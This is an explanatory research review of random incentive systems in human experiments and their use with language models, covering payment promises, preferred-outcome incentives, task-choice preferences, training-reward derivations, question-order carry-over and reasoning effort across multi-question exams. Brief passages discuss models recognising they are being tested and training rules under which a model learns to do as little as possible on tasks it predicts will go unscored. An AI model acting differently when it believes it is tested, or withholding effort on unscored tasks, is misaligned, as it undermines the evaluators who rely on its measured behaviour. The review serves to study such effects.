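### Whether Part B is the right standard

People reach Part B after 24 other choices, so in this respect it resembles the framed control more than a task given alone. To see whether this matters, Calford and Chakraborty recruited the 490 people in the single-task groups in March 2025. These groups did not differ significantly from Part B on any of the four tasks, although the difference on the multiplied-out task was close to significant (p = 0.06). They conclude that having seen more questions doesn't explain their results.

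That conclusion is too strong. All four percentages were 4 to 11 points higher in Part B. Across the three gamble tasks, people chose the safer option an average of about 8 points more often in Part B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14. Completing Part A may have made them more cautious. The samples may also have differed, since the experimenters recruited them almost two years apart.

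The choice of standard changes which tasks seem to have a problem. The two-stage task passed when compared with Part B, but people chose the safer option 14 points more often under the RIS than in the single-task group (95% interval about 5 to 23). For the multiplied-out task, the gap is 21 points compared with Part B but only 10 compared with the single-task group. Part B better isolates the effect of the payment rule, while the single-task group is a better guide to choices people face on their own.

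The VRIS also needs more people and longer sessions than separate groups do. Each person repeats only one task in Part B, and about half do so without pay, so 1,003 people produced 517 answers under single-task incentives. The separate groups produced almost as many from 490 people, in sessions about half as long. But in the VRIS the same people also answer the other tasks, which makes the joint tests and the correction possible. Adding Part B also halves the chance that each task in Part A will count, so unless the experimenter raises the prizes, people have less reason to be careful than in the RIS session being tested.

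The evidence for the method so far comes from one working paper, with online participants and prizes of $10 or less. With larger prizes, people might concentrate enough in Part A to shrink the gap in the dot task. They would also have more to gain from combining their choices, so the effect on the gambles is harder to predict.

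## What being scored means to an AI model

The people in these experiments wanted the money, so a one-in-twenty chance of $7 was worth something to them. An experimenter can also tell a language model that one of its tasks, drawn at random, will be scored. Whether that gives the model any reason to answer differently depends on what "scored" means, and it could mean at least four things.

| What "scored" means | Example | How a random draw could affect answers |
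|---|---|---|
| A promise of payment or a grade | The prompt offers $0.50 for a correct answer | Only through the words that announce it |
| A promise to carry out a choice | The prompt says the model will do whichever task it picks | Only through the words that announce it |
| An outcome actually carried out | The model does the task it picked | Only if the outcome enters the context before a later answer |
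| A reward in training | A program adjusts the model after scoring an answer | By deciding which score changes the model |

A model's answer depends on its context, on random sampling and on its weights, the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Outside training, the weights stay fixed. Suppose an experimenter finishes a session of twenty tasks, randomly draws task 7, scores the answer nine out of ten and records the score in a spreadsheet. Announcing the draw beforehand may have affected the answers, but the draw itself can't have, because it took place after the model had given them.

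In experiments with people, too, a die rolled at the end of a session can't affect earlier answers. But participants would soon stop trusting a laboratory that never paid them. A model with fixed weights has no record of earlier sessions unless someone puts one in the context. If it treats a promise to score one task as credible, it learned to do so in training.

Whether the experimenter keeps the promise therefore makes no difference to a single choice in a fresh context. Suppose the prompt tells the model to pick task A or task B and then do it, and the model writes "A". The probability of that "A" is the same whether the program then lets the model do the task or stops it immediately. In a sequential session, keeping the promise can matter because the finished work may stay in the context when the model makes its next choice.

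### What people and GPT were told in 2023

In an early comparison of people and a model, only the people heard about a random draw. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and 347 Americans to divide 100 points between two uses at varying prices in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. The study included 25 such decisions in each of four areas: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes.

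The human participants received $6 for taking part. The researchers told them that one in thirty would also get a bonus, and that a random draw would select a section and then one of its 25 decisions. Each decision therefore had a 1 in 3,000 chance of counting. The food decisions were openly hypothetical, and the bonus was a fixed $50 if the draw picked that section.

GPT was instructed to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most. The questions were about assets that paid dollars, but the prompts offered GPT no reward for its answers and didn't mention a random draw.

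GPT was nevertheless more consistent than people. Its average CCEI ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 across the four areas, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. A model can evidently give very consistent answers without being offered even an imaginary payment.

The wording of the prices mattered much more. When Chen and colleagues changed "1 point returns $0.80" to "1.25 points return $1", GPT's average CCEI for sharing money fell from 0.997 to 0.698, although the available choices were the same. The new wording also made people less consistent about risk and time, but GPT's consistency fell more.

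It also isn't clear whether GPT's 25 decisions shared a context. The researchers sent the rounds "continuously, without interruption", which could describe one conversation or 25 separate requests in quick succession. Consistent answers across separate requests would be much stronger evidence that GPT had stable preferences, because in one conversation it could have followed the pattern of its earlier answers.

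### Offering a model money

*Artificial Effort* tested the promise of payment directly on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, including adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

One prompt offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no compensation. Two more repeated these statements and also told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. The fifth mentioned neither money nor a human role.

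The models were right 68.6% of the time when offered money and 68.1% when told there was none. With the human role, accuracy was 68.6% in both cases, and with the neutral prompt it was 68.5%. Each average combines 3,680 answers, so the half-point difference has a margin of error of about two points. An average gain of five points would have been easy to see.

The results for particular models are much less precise. With 20 attempts at a task, a difference of ten percentage points is two correct answers. The published tables also contain several p-values greater than 1, which is impossible, but the estimated effects are all small compared with their standard errors.

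One objection is that four of the eight tasks left little room for improvement, since the models already averaged between 90% and 100% on them with the neutral prompt. The models did poorly on three others, including Sudoku (25% correct) and counting zeros in a table (27%), but they may not have been able to do better. A person offered a bonus can recount the zeros, but a model that recounts them may misread the table again.

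The experiment also gave models few ways to try harder for the bonus. Every response, including any reasoning before the answer, had to fit within 2,048 tokens and 120 seconds, and the researchers had already set reasoning effort to "high" on models where it was adjustable.

The computation for each token may be roughly fixed, but a model can write fifty tokens of reasoning or a thousand, and the prompt can influence how many it writes. So the researchers' own explanation is too strong when it says that each request triggers a fixed computation and that a model is therefore always working as hard as it can.

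### Offering outcomes that a model ranks highly

A model may also have no use for fifty cents. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead offered each of seven models outcomes it had ranked highly.

The researchers first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote entries for imaginary competitions in four kinds of writing: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

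Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the majority decided. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test appeals for effort, descriptions of the model's skill, and harmful outcomes. A result of 50% means the change made no difference.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Wins, excluding ties | 95% interval |
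|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' favorite outcomes barely improved their work, if at all. None of the 28 combinations of model and type of writing showed a reliable improvement. Each combination had only 300 comparisons, and after correction for 28 tests, the high-ranked entries would have needed to win about 59% of them to qualify. The test could therefore have missed a modest response in a single model. The overall average is much more precise, and it rules out an effect nearly as large as that of asking for more effort.

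Zhou and Ackerman address the ceiling objection by comparing entries written for high-ranked outcomes with the ordinary entries from the effort test. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time. Entries written after an appeal for effort easily beat the same ordinary entries, so the models could have written better entries for the high-ranked outcomes than they did.

Essay quality didn't differ more when a model ranked the outcomes further apart, as would be expected if the outcomes just weren't attractive enough. Even a promise to save 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

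The models may also have realized that there was no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman answer that harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work, so the models were not ignoring promises made in this way. The drop in quality shows that the promises affected the models, but not that the models believed them. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a model could write a worse entry because of that training even if it treats the competition as fiction. A model might work harder for a good cause only if it believes the cause is real, but do worse work whenever a harmful one is mentioned.

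The effect of the appeals also needs careful interpretation, because a model that writes a longer and more sophisticated essay when the prompt demands its best work may just be following an instruction. The experiment shows that the model's writing can improve, which is all Zhou and Ackerman need from this comparison, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to win.

### Reported motivation and the choice of task

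Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reach a more positive conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions the models did the tasks, and an AI judge scored the results. Tasks with higher ratings tended to get higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.33.

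The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that motivation improved the work. The models gave low ratings to repetitive or exhausting tasks, such as counting from 1 to 1 billion. No model could finish that in one response, so any model would score badly on completion, however high its motivation rating. The ratings may partly be forecasts of how well the task will go.

To separate the two, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence to the prompt. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation, but the effects on effort and performance varied from model to model. Presenting the money as something the model could lose worked better for every model except Llama, and made responses longer. So a promise alone can change how much a model writes, which contradicts the explanation in *Artificial Effort*.

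Discouragement had a clearer effect. When the prompt called the work meaningless, or said that the task was probably too hard and "there is no point in trying hard", the models wrote less and scored lower. But "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction not to try, so the models may again have been obeying the prompt.

The disagreement with Zhou and Ackerman mostly disappears when the task is the same. Neither team found that a promised reward consistently improves performance. Nahum and colleagues did find that models became more likely to choose one of two tasks when the $1,000 was attached to it. The models also tended to choose the task they had rated higher in a separate session. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average.

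This matters for the RIS because a session can involve choices, work, or both. Picking the option it prefers may take a model no extra effort. A model could choose honestly between two outcomes and still write an equally good essay for either. So Zhou and Ackerman's result gives reason to doubt that a score will make a model work harder, but it doesn't show that the model would misreport its preferences.

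None of these experiments varied the chance that a promised payment would be made. If a guaranteed $0.50 has no effect on accuracy, a one-in-twenty chance of $0.50 probably has none either. The effect on choices is less clear, because $1,000 did influence them. A model might respond to a small chance of $1,000 in proportion to the odds, or it might react to the mention of money and ignore the odds. All the models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

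### When the model has to do what it chooses

An experimenter who doubts that models care about money can use the work itself as the incentive. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks or questions and told them to pick one from each pair and do it. For example, a model that chooses to convert 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius rather than 20 has to write 40 answers.

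The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This was true for outputs of the same length, so the models weren't simply saving tokens. In another experiment, they strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they had produced when they could write anything.

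Wang and colleagues compare their method to the incentive-compatible procedures of experimental economics, with the chosen task taking the place of money. They also argue that it helps when models recognize that they are being tested. A model that suspects a test still has to do the task it picks, and it is hard to see which choice would impress the examiner.

The second argument seems better than the first. A model that picks the longer list will produce more text, but that is a drawback for the model only if it would rather not produce it. The model's choices vary with the amount and kind of work, which suggests that the description of the work matters. However, all three experiments required the model to do the chosen task, so they can't show whether it would have chosen differently if the question had been hypothetical.

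Researchers don't always let the model finish the task it chose. Wang and colleagues had models choose between tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations, but cut the responses off after 300 tokens to save money. Nahum and colleagues say their models had to carry out the chosen task, but according to their methods section, they stopped each response just before the work began. *Social Priors* (2026) prompts the model to complete its chosen task, but measures its preference from the probabilities of the letters A and B as the first token. This gives the full choice probability in one step, so the model doesn't need to finish the task.

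Wang and colleagues defend the 300-token limit by pointing out that the model doesn't know about it when it chooses. They are right, and the same defense applies to the other two studies. Stopping early can't bias a single choice made in a fresh context. It would be a problem if a model had learned that researchers usually stop it, or if the session continued with the unfinished work still in context.

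Developers also run tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic has published revealed preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a model's release. These results cover only Anthropic's own models and five properties of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. There is similar work in research on AI welfare, where *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines what a model says about its preferences with non-verbal tests of its behavior.

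Each trial in the experiments by Wang and colleagues is a single task. An RIS version would put twenty such choices in one context, draw one at random, and have the model do only the task it picked there. The promise to the model would then be real, and the prizes would be tasks, which models demonstrably distinguish between. This would be worthwhile only if the models' rankings are stable enough, which is a separate question.

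### When the score is a training reward

The training program raises the probability of answers that received high rewards and lowers the probability of the others, whether or not the model believes a promise of reward or wants anything. If the program rewards one randomly drawn task per session, the draw affects how training changes the model, even if no prompt mentions the draw.

The following argument is an original derivation and not a published result, though it uses only the standard formula for this kind of training. Suppose a model answers n tasks in one context and receives scores s1, s2, …, sn. The program draws a task at random, with equal chances, and uses its score as the reward for the session. Averaged over the draw, the reward is

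(s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

which is the mean score. The model therefore has the same expected reward as if the program had scored every task and used the mean.

The same is true of the changes to its weights. Let gk be the direction in which the program would have to change the weights to make answer k more likely. This is the gradient of the logarithm of that answer's probability. The basic method multiplies the reward by the sum of these directions:

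reward × (g1 + g2 + … + gn)

The random choice of task affects only the reward, and the average reward over that choice is the mean score across the session's tasks. Rewarding one randomly chosen task therefore gives the same expected gradient as rewarding the mean score.

They differ in how noisy each update is. Suppose a model gets 15 of 20 answers right. Under the mean, its reward is 0.75. Under the random draw it is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. If V is the variance of the scores within a session, the draw adds

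the average of V × |g1 + g2 + … + gn|²

to the total variance of the update. This is zero if all the scores in a session are equal, since it then doesn't matter which one the program draws. In a session of 20 unrelated tasks, each either right or wrong with the same probability, the reward itself has 20 times the variance of the mean. The program needs more sessions to average out the noise, but it has to grade only one answer in each.

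The equality is exact only when the update is proportional to the reward. Some training programs divide rewards by their spread or cap the size of updates, and in those programs the random draw and the mean can push the model in slightly different directions.

Neither rule trains the model to treat its tasks separately. To see why, consider the part of the expected update that comes from answer k. The scores on earlier tasks were already settled when the model wrote that answer, so their contribution averages out to zero. This leaves the average of

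gk × (sk + sk+1 + … + sn) / n

The first term, sk, rewards the answer for doing well on its own task, and the other terms reward it for raising the scores on later tasks.

Suppose the first of two tasks is to summarize an article and the second is to answer questions about it with only the model's own summary in the context. A short summary scores 0.8 but leads to a score of 0.5 on the questions. Long notes score 0.6 as a summary but lead to 0.9 on the questions. The mean score is 0.65 with the short summary and 0.75 with the notes. Training that applies the reward to the whole session therefore teaches the model to write notes, whether the reward is the mean score or the score on one randomly chosen task.

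The program can instead credit only the answer to the task it drew. If it draws task k, it uses sk × gk as the update and ignores the other answers. The expected contribution from answer k is then the average of

gk × sk / n

The terms for later tasks are gone. In the example, the model now learns to write the short summary, because 0.8 is better than 0.6 and the effect on the questions no longer counts. The drawback is that the program no longer maximizes the mean score of the session.

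This removes a reason to help later tasks, but earlier answers can still affect later ones. The model's earlier summary is still in the context during the second task, and training still rewards the model for using whatever it finds there. The model also uses the same weights for every task, so an update from one can change how it handles another. In a battery, the model may also reason about all the tasks before giving its first answer. That reasoning belongs to no single task, so the program needs a rule for crediting it.

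The draw must also be unpredictable. If the prompt announces which task will count, as in a framed control, only that task's score affects training. If the program also penalizes long responses, the model will learn to do as little as possible on the other tasks.

Even when a model can't predict which task will be scored, a penalty on length can reduce its effort, much as a small chance of payment might reduce a person's. Suppose that thinking longer about a task raises its score by 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.02. The extra thinking is worthwhile if the reward is the sum of ten scores. But if the reward is one of the ten scores, drawn at random, thinking longer raises the expected reward by only 0.01 and still incurs the full penalty, so training discourages it. The program can correct this by multiplying the drawn score by ten, just as an experimenter can raise the prizes.

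## How earlier tasks in the context change a model's answers and effort

In people, one task can affect another through memory, mood or a wish to balance what the final draw might pay. Earlier tasks can affect a language model's answers without any of these, because the tasks and its own answers are part of the text it works from. Changing an earlier answer from "yes" to "no" can change the probabilities for its next answer, even if the model doesn't care about the score.

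Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three ways of presenting tasks, which differ in the text that comes before each answer. Here t1, t2, …, tn are the tasks and a1, a2, …, an are the answers.

| Presentation | Probability the model uses for its answer to task k |
|---|---|
| Fresh-context | P(ak given tk) |
| Sequential | P(ak given t1, a1, …, tk−1, ak−1, tk) |
| Battery | P(ak given t1, …, tn, a1, …, ak−1) |

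A model isolates its tasks if the sequential or battery probability always equals the fresh-context probability, regardless of what the other tasks were or how the model answered them.

Carry-over can come from the text of another task or from the answer to it. For example, a question about crime might make a model more cautious about a later question on immigration, whatever it said about crime, or having written "yes" once might make it more likely to write "yes" again. An experimenter who deletes the earlier answers but keeps the questions removes only the second kind. If the program shows outcomes or keeps the model's reasoning in the context, those can also affect later answers.

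### A simple model of repetition

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a very simple form of carry-over between two yes/no questions. With probability r, the second answer repeats the first. Otherwise, the respondent answers the second question as if it were alone. When question B comes after question A, this gives

P(yes to B) = r × P(yes to A) + (1 − r) × P(yes to B alone)

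Suppose a model says yes to A 80% of the time and to B 40% of the time when it sees each question alone, and r is 0.25. When B comes second, the model says yes to it with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so carry-over raises the share from 40% to 50%. When A comes second, the share saying yes to it falls from 80% to 70%. Each share moves by r times the 40-point gap between the original shares, or 10 points.

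Repetition therefore doesn't change the averages when the two questions have the same share of yes answers. Suppose the model says yes 60% of the time when asked either question alone. It will still say yes to each 60% of the time in a session. But the two answers would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if they were independent, and they match 64% of the time when r is 0.25. Comparing only the averages with a single-task baseline would miss this kind of change, which the VRIS can detect.

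The repetition model also predicts that the two answers disagree equally often in either order, which an experimenter can check without knowing r. In the example with 80% and 40%, they disagree 42% of the time whichever question comes first, compared with 56% for answers from separate contexts. Researchers call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because they first derived it from a theory of question order that uses the mathematics of quantum physics. Kang shows that ordinary repetition produces it too.

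Human answers often satisfy the equality. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share of people who rated the two politicians differently was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. The equality can hold without people simply repeating their earlier answers. If they did repeat them, questions with very different averages should affect each other more, but Kang cites human data in which the correlation between the difference in averages and the size of the effect was only 0.04.

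### Writing each possible answer into the conversation

An experimenter could estimate r by running the session many times and comparing the model's answers to B after a yes to A with its answers after a no. But if the model answers yes to A in 99 runs out of 100, it takes thousands of runs to learn much about its answers to B after a no.

Kang avoids this with a forced-branch method. The program asks question A and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from the model. It then writes "yes" into the conversation as the model's answer, asks question B and reads the probabilities again. It goes back, replaces "yes" with "no", and does the same for B. It then repeats the whole procedure with the questions in reverse order. Kang calculates the overall probability of a yes to B by weighting its probability in each branch by the probability of that branch's answer to A.

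In the example, the model would say yes to B with probability 0.55 after a yes to A and 0.30 after a no. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.5, as before, and the difference between them is 0.25, which is r. The two branches can also show whether the text of question A affects the answer to B. Repetition can only lower the probability of a yes to B after a no to A, so if that probability were 0.45 instead of 0.30, above the 0.40 from a fresh context, something other than repetition would have to be raising it.

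Kang tried the method on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old opinion surveys, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model. Changing the order of the questions shifted the two "yes" shares by a combined total of more than 30 percentage points in 14 pairs and less than 3 in the other four.

The model also put nearly all of its probability on one answer in most cases. Kang calls a pair saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where the program measured it. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, which was possible for eight pairs, seven of those were saturated.

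Saturation can hide moderate carry-over and exaggerate strong carry-over. Suppose an earlier answer pushes the model towards yes just enough to raise a probability of 50% to 62%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise 99.9% only to 99.94%, a change too small to notice. But a push strong enough to overcome the model's certainty can reverse the answer. The measured change then depends mostly on how close the model was to switching. Kang's results show that order can greatly change the answers of a nearly certain model, but they are a poor basis for estimating a typical r.

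The results also don't fit the repetition model very well. Simple repetition predicts the same share of conflicting answers in both orders, but the shares differed by more than 2 percentage points in 13 of the 18 pairs. One possible explanation is that the AI model repeats a yes more readily than a no, and another is that it repeats itself more in one order than in the other. Kang works out what each would look like, but so many answers were near 0% or 100% that the two couldn't be distinguished in this experiment.

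Some of the effect came from the answer labels. For 13 pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice with the letters swapped. In one pair, the changes in the two "yes" shares added up to 156 points with one set of labels and 5 with the other. These results come from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Personality questionnaires with and without a history

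Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, tested seven models from 2022 to 2024. The models used a five-point scale to rate how well each of 120 statements, such as "worry about things", described them. The study compared fresh contexts, where each statement started a new conversation, with sequential sessions, where the earlier statements and ratings stayed in the context.

Keeping the history usually made a model more consistent from one run to the next. When the researchers ran the questionnaire three times, with the five answer options in a different order each time, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same rating in all three runs to 45% of statements in fresh contexts and to 91% with the history. But when they reworded the instructions instead, its agreement across runs fell from 53% in fresh contexts to 33% with the history. Llama-3.1-8B also became less consistent with a history when they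 varied the temperature.

The first few ratings stay in the context and act as examples for the rest, so the 91% is not good evidence of a stable personality. Sandhan and colleagues tested the effect of earlier ratings by limiting GPT-3.5-Turbo's context to its most recent statements and ratings. The more of them the context included, the closer the model's answers came to those it gave with the full history. Some of the consistency probably came from the reminder of earlier answers, as with Camerer's participants, who rarely revised their choices after seeing them again.

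Sandhan and colleagues then changed every earlier rating in the context to the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models had picked only two or three times in 120. After this change, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it entirely.

In the repetition model, r was about a quarter for the two GPT models and close to 1 for the other two. These figures overstate the effect of one earlier answer, because by the end of the questionnaire the context contained over a hundred identical answers. A model may also treat a long run of the same answer as a pattern it should continue. But the test still shows that the ratings in the context affected later ratings, because the statements themselves hadn't changed.

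Sandhan and colleagues also varied the order of the statements by shuffling them, grouping them by personality trait, or cycling through the five traits. The average trait scores of the two GPT models barely changed, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait.

Yet the two GPT models' scores changed more between fresh contexts and sessions with a history than those of Gemini-1.5-Flash or Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who tested only whether order mattered would have wrongly concluded that the GPT models answered each statement independently. Different orders can all push a model towards the same profile, and averaging about two dozen ratings for each trait can hide changes in individual answers. Shuffling tasks can therefore reveal carry-over, but unchanged scores don't rule it out.

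### Question order in a simulated survey

To tell whether question order changed an answer, an experimenter needs to know how often the answer changes when the order stays the same. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, measured changes both with and without reordering. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash descriptions of fictional South Koreans and had it answer a survey about media and technology as each of them. The survey was a battery, with all 36 questions in every prompt. The model answered for 1,141 personas three times with the questions in a fixed order and once with a random order for each persona.

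The main results covered eight yes/no questions about the services people use. Up to 14% of personas changed their answer to a question between two runs in the fixed order, and up to 32% did between a fixed-order run and the random-order run. Some answers would change even if the order stayed the same, because the model sampled them at a temperature of 1. Without the repeated fixed-order runs, an experimenter might have attributed all of the 32% to order.

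Random changes largely cancel out in the averages, which never differed by more than 2.8 percentage points between two fixed-order runs. Changing the order had a larger effect on four questions.

| Service | Fixed order | Random order | Actual survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| Paid content subscription | 40.1% | 49.8% | – |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 13.8% |
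| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | – |

In the fixed order, the question about short-form video came right after questions about streaming services and YouTube. Kim and Cho suggest that this position may partly explain the low figure for short-form video. If so, the earlier questions led the model to say yes less often. Repeating its previous answers would have had the opposite effect, because the short-form figures include only personas who said they used streaming services, and all of those also said they used YouTube. The model may have treated short-form video as an alternative to the other services, or as something the YouTube question had already covered.

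The random order brought the short-form figure closer to the real survey but moved the generative AI figure further away. Each question still shared a prompt with 35 others, so the comparison can't show how the personas would have answered it alone.

### Stable self-descriptions in long conversations

Some answers hardly change over a long conversation. *Stick to Your Role!* (2024) studied the stability of the personal values that models express. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model to play a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave it no persona. The model then talked for 18 turns with a partner who listened and asked simple questions without offering opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire scored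 from 0 to 36.

The average scores for the three personas changed by 0.2 points or less between turn 6 and turn 18. But when three AI raters scored what the model had said in the conversation, their average symptom score fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and by 2.4 for the moderate one. The drop for the high-symptom persona ranged from 1.6 points in Claude to 5.5 in GPT 5.1. The raters agreed with each other less as the conversations went on, so their later scores are less reliable.

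A model can therefore keep describing itself in the same way while the rest of its text changes. In a session that mixes questions with work, steady answers to the questions wouldn't guarantee that the work stayed the same. The stable self-reports are also weaker evidence of isolation than they seem, because the instructions told the model what kind of person to play, and it could answer the questionnaire from that description each time. The researchers also designed the conversation to have as little influence as possible, whereas the tasks in an RIS session often resemble each other closely.

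### Several hard problems in one prompt

Other tasks in the context can also affect how well a model does tasks that require work. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for 34 models on mathematics, science and programming problems. Each prompt contained several problems and told the model to answer them one by one. Each problem appeared once in every position, so a model couldn't do better or worse just because the hard problems came last.

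The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of math problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH500 is harder, and AIME 2024 is a competition for strong high-school students. The "together" figures are averages over prompts containing 3 to 12 problems for GSM8K, 3 to 9 for MATH500 and 2 to 5 for AIME.

| Model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, together | MATH500, alone | MATH500, together | AIME 2024, alone | AIME 2024, together |
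|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 72.9 | 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5 | 89.1 | 93.0 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 16.5 |

Putting several problems in one prompt barely changed these models' scores on easy problems, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points on the hardest ones. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overthinking, in which a model writes long, repetitive reasoning even about fairly simple problems. Running out of space doesn't seem to be the main reason, because raising the response limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens had a negligible effect.

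Models trained to reason briefly lost less accuracy when a prompt contained several problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and L1-Qwen-1.5B-Exact both solved about 84% of MATH500 problems when given one at a time. With several in the prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 42%, while L1-Qwen-1.5B-Exact, which developers had trained to control the length of its reasoning, solved 72%.

Putting several problems in one prompt can change which of two models scores higher. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B beat another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, by 83% to 73% on single MATH500 problems, but lost by 42% to 54% when problems shared a prompt. Scoring one random task from a battery would therefore give an unbiased estimate of how well a model does in that battery, but it could be a bad estimate of how well the model does the same task alone. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less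 accuracy when problems share a prompt.

### How reasoning models divide their effort

Putting several tasks in one prompt is more of a problem when they also share a limited amount of reasoning. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once and had a fixed budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. Its instructions were to get as many points as possible, and it could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them later.

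Fan and colleagues divided each model's reasoning into passages about particular questions and counted the tokens in each. This is approximate, because a passage that mentions one question may contain work on another. They then correlated effort with a question's position in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of −1 with position would mean that effort always fell as the exam went on, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

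| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of effort with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Share of questions seriously attempted | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The correlations are averages over all seven models. The last row covers the five models the researchers ran themselves, and counts a question as seriously attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in at least two separate passages. Two newer models seriously attempted an even smaller share of the questions on the longest exams, 23% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 29% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

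The models mostly answered the questions in the order they appeared and put less effort into later ones. They put more effort into harder questions, but this relationship weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues think a model keeps working once it has started a difficult question, without having decided beforehand that the question deserves more effort. The number of points a question was worth made little difference to the effort the models put into it.

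This habit is harmless if the exam starts with the easy, valuable questions. In one version, where easier questions were worth more points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models lost 16 to 19 percentage points of the available score on average when the hard questions came first instead of last. Telling models to plan their reasoning helped them spread it over more questions but didn't make them favor the valuable ones. On 20-question exams, the five locally run models seriously attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

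Fan and colleagues found the same pattern when they had four of the models predict what short programs would return. The models put less effort into later questions (a correlation of −0.42), and points made almost no difference to effort (about 0.02).

Points matter here because they play the same role as the chance of being drawn in an RIS. Suppose a correct answer to task k is worth vk points. The model's expected score on the exam is

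v1 × P(correct on 1) + … + vn × P(correct on n)

If every correct answer is instead worth one point but task k has probability pk of being scored, the expected score is the same sum with pk in place of vk. A model that ignores a question's points when dividing its effort might well ignore the question's chance of being scored too. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, and a model might respond to odds differently from points. In an ordinary RIS, every task is equally likely to be scored, so the more immediate concern is that the last tasks may get little or no effort because of their position.

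In the exams, a model that uses many tokens on the first question has fewer left for the others, even if every answer is certain to count. The resulting drop in effort would look like dilution in the data, but its cause would be the token limit, and raising the reward wouldn't create more tokens. The experimenter could remove that constraint by giving each task its own token budget.

Pan and Fan each used batteries of tasks. A sequential session might have less of this problem because the model answers each task in a separate response. But the context still grows, and a long solution to one task could distract the model from the next. Their results don't show how large that effect would be.

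### When putting tasks together helps

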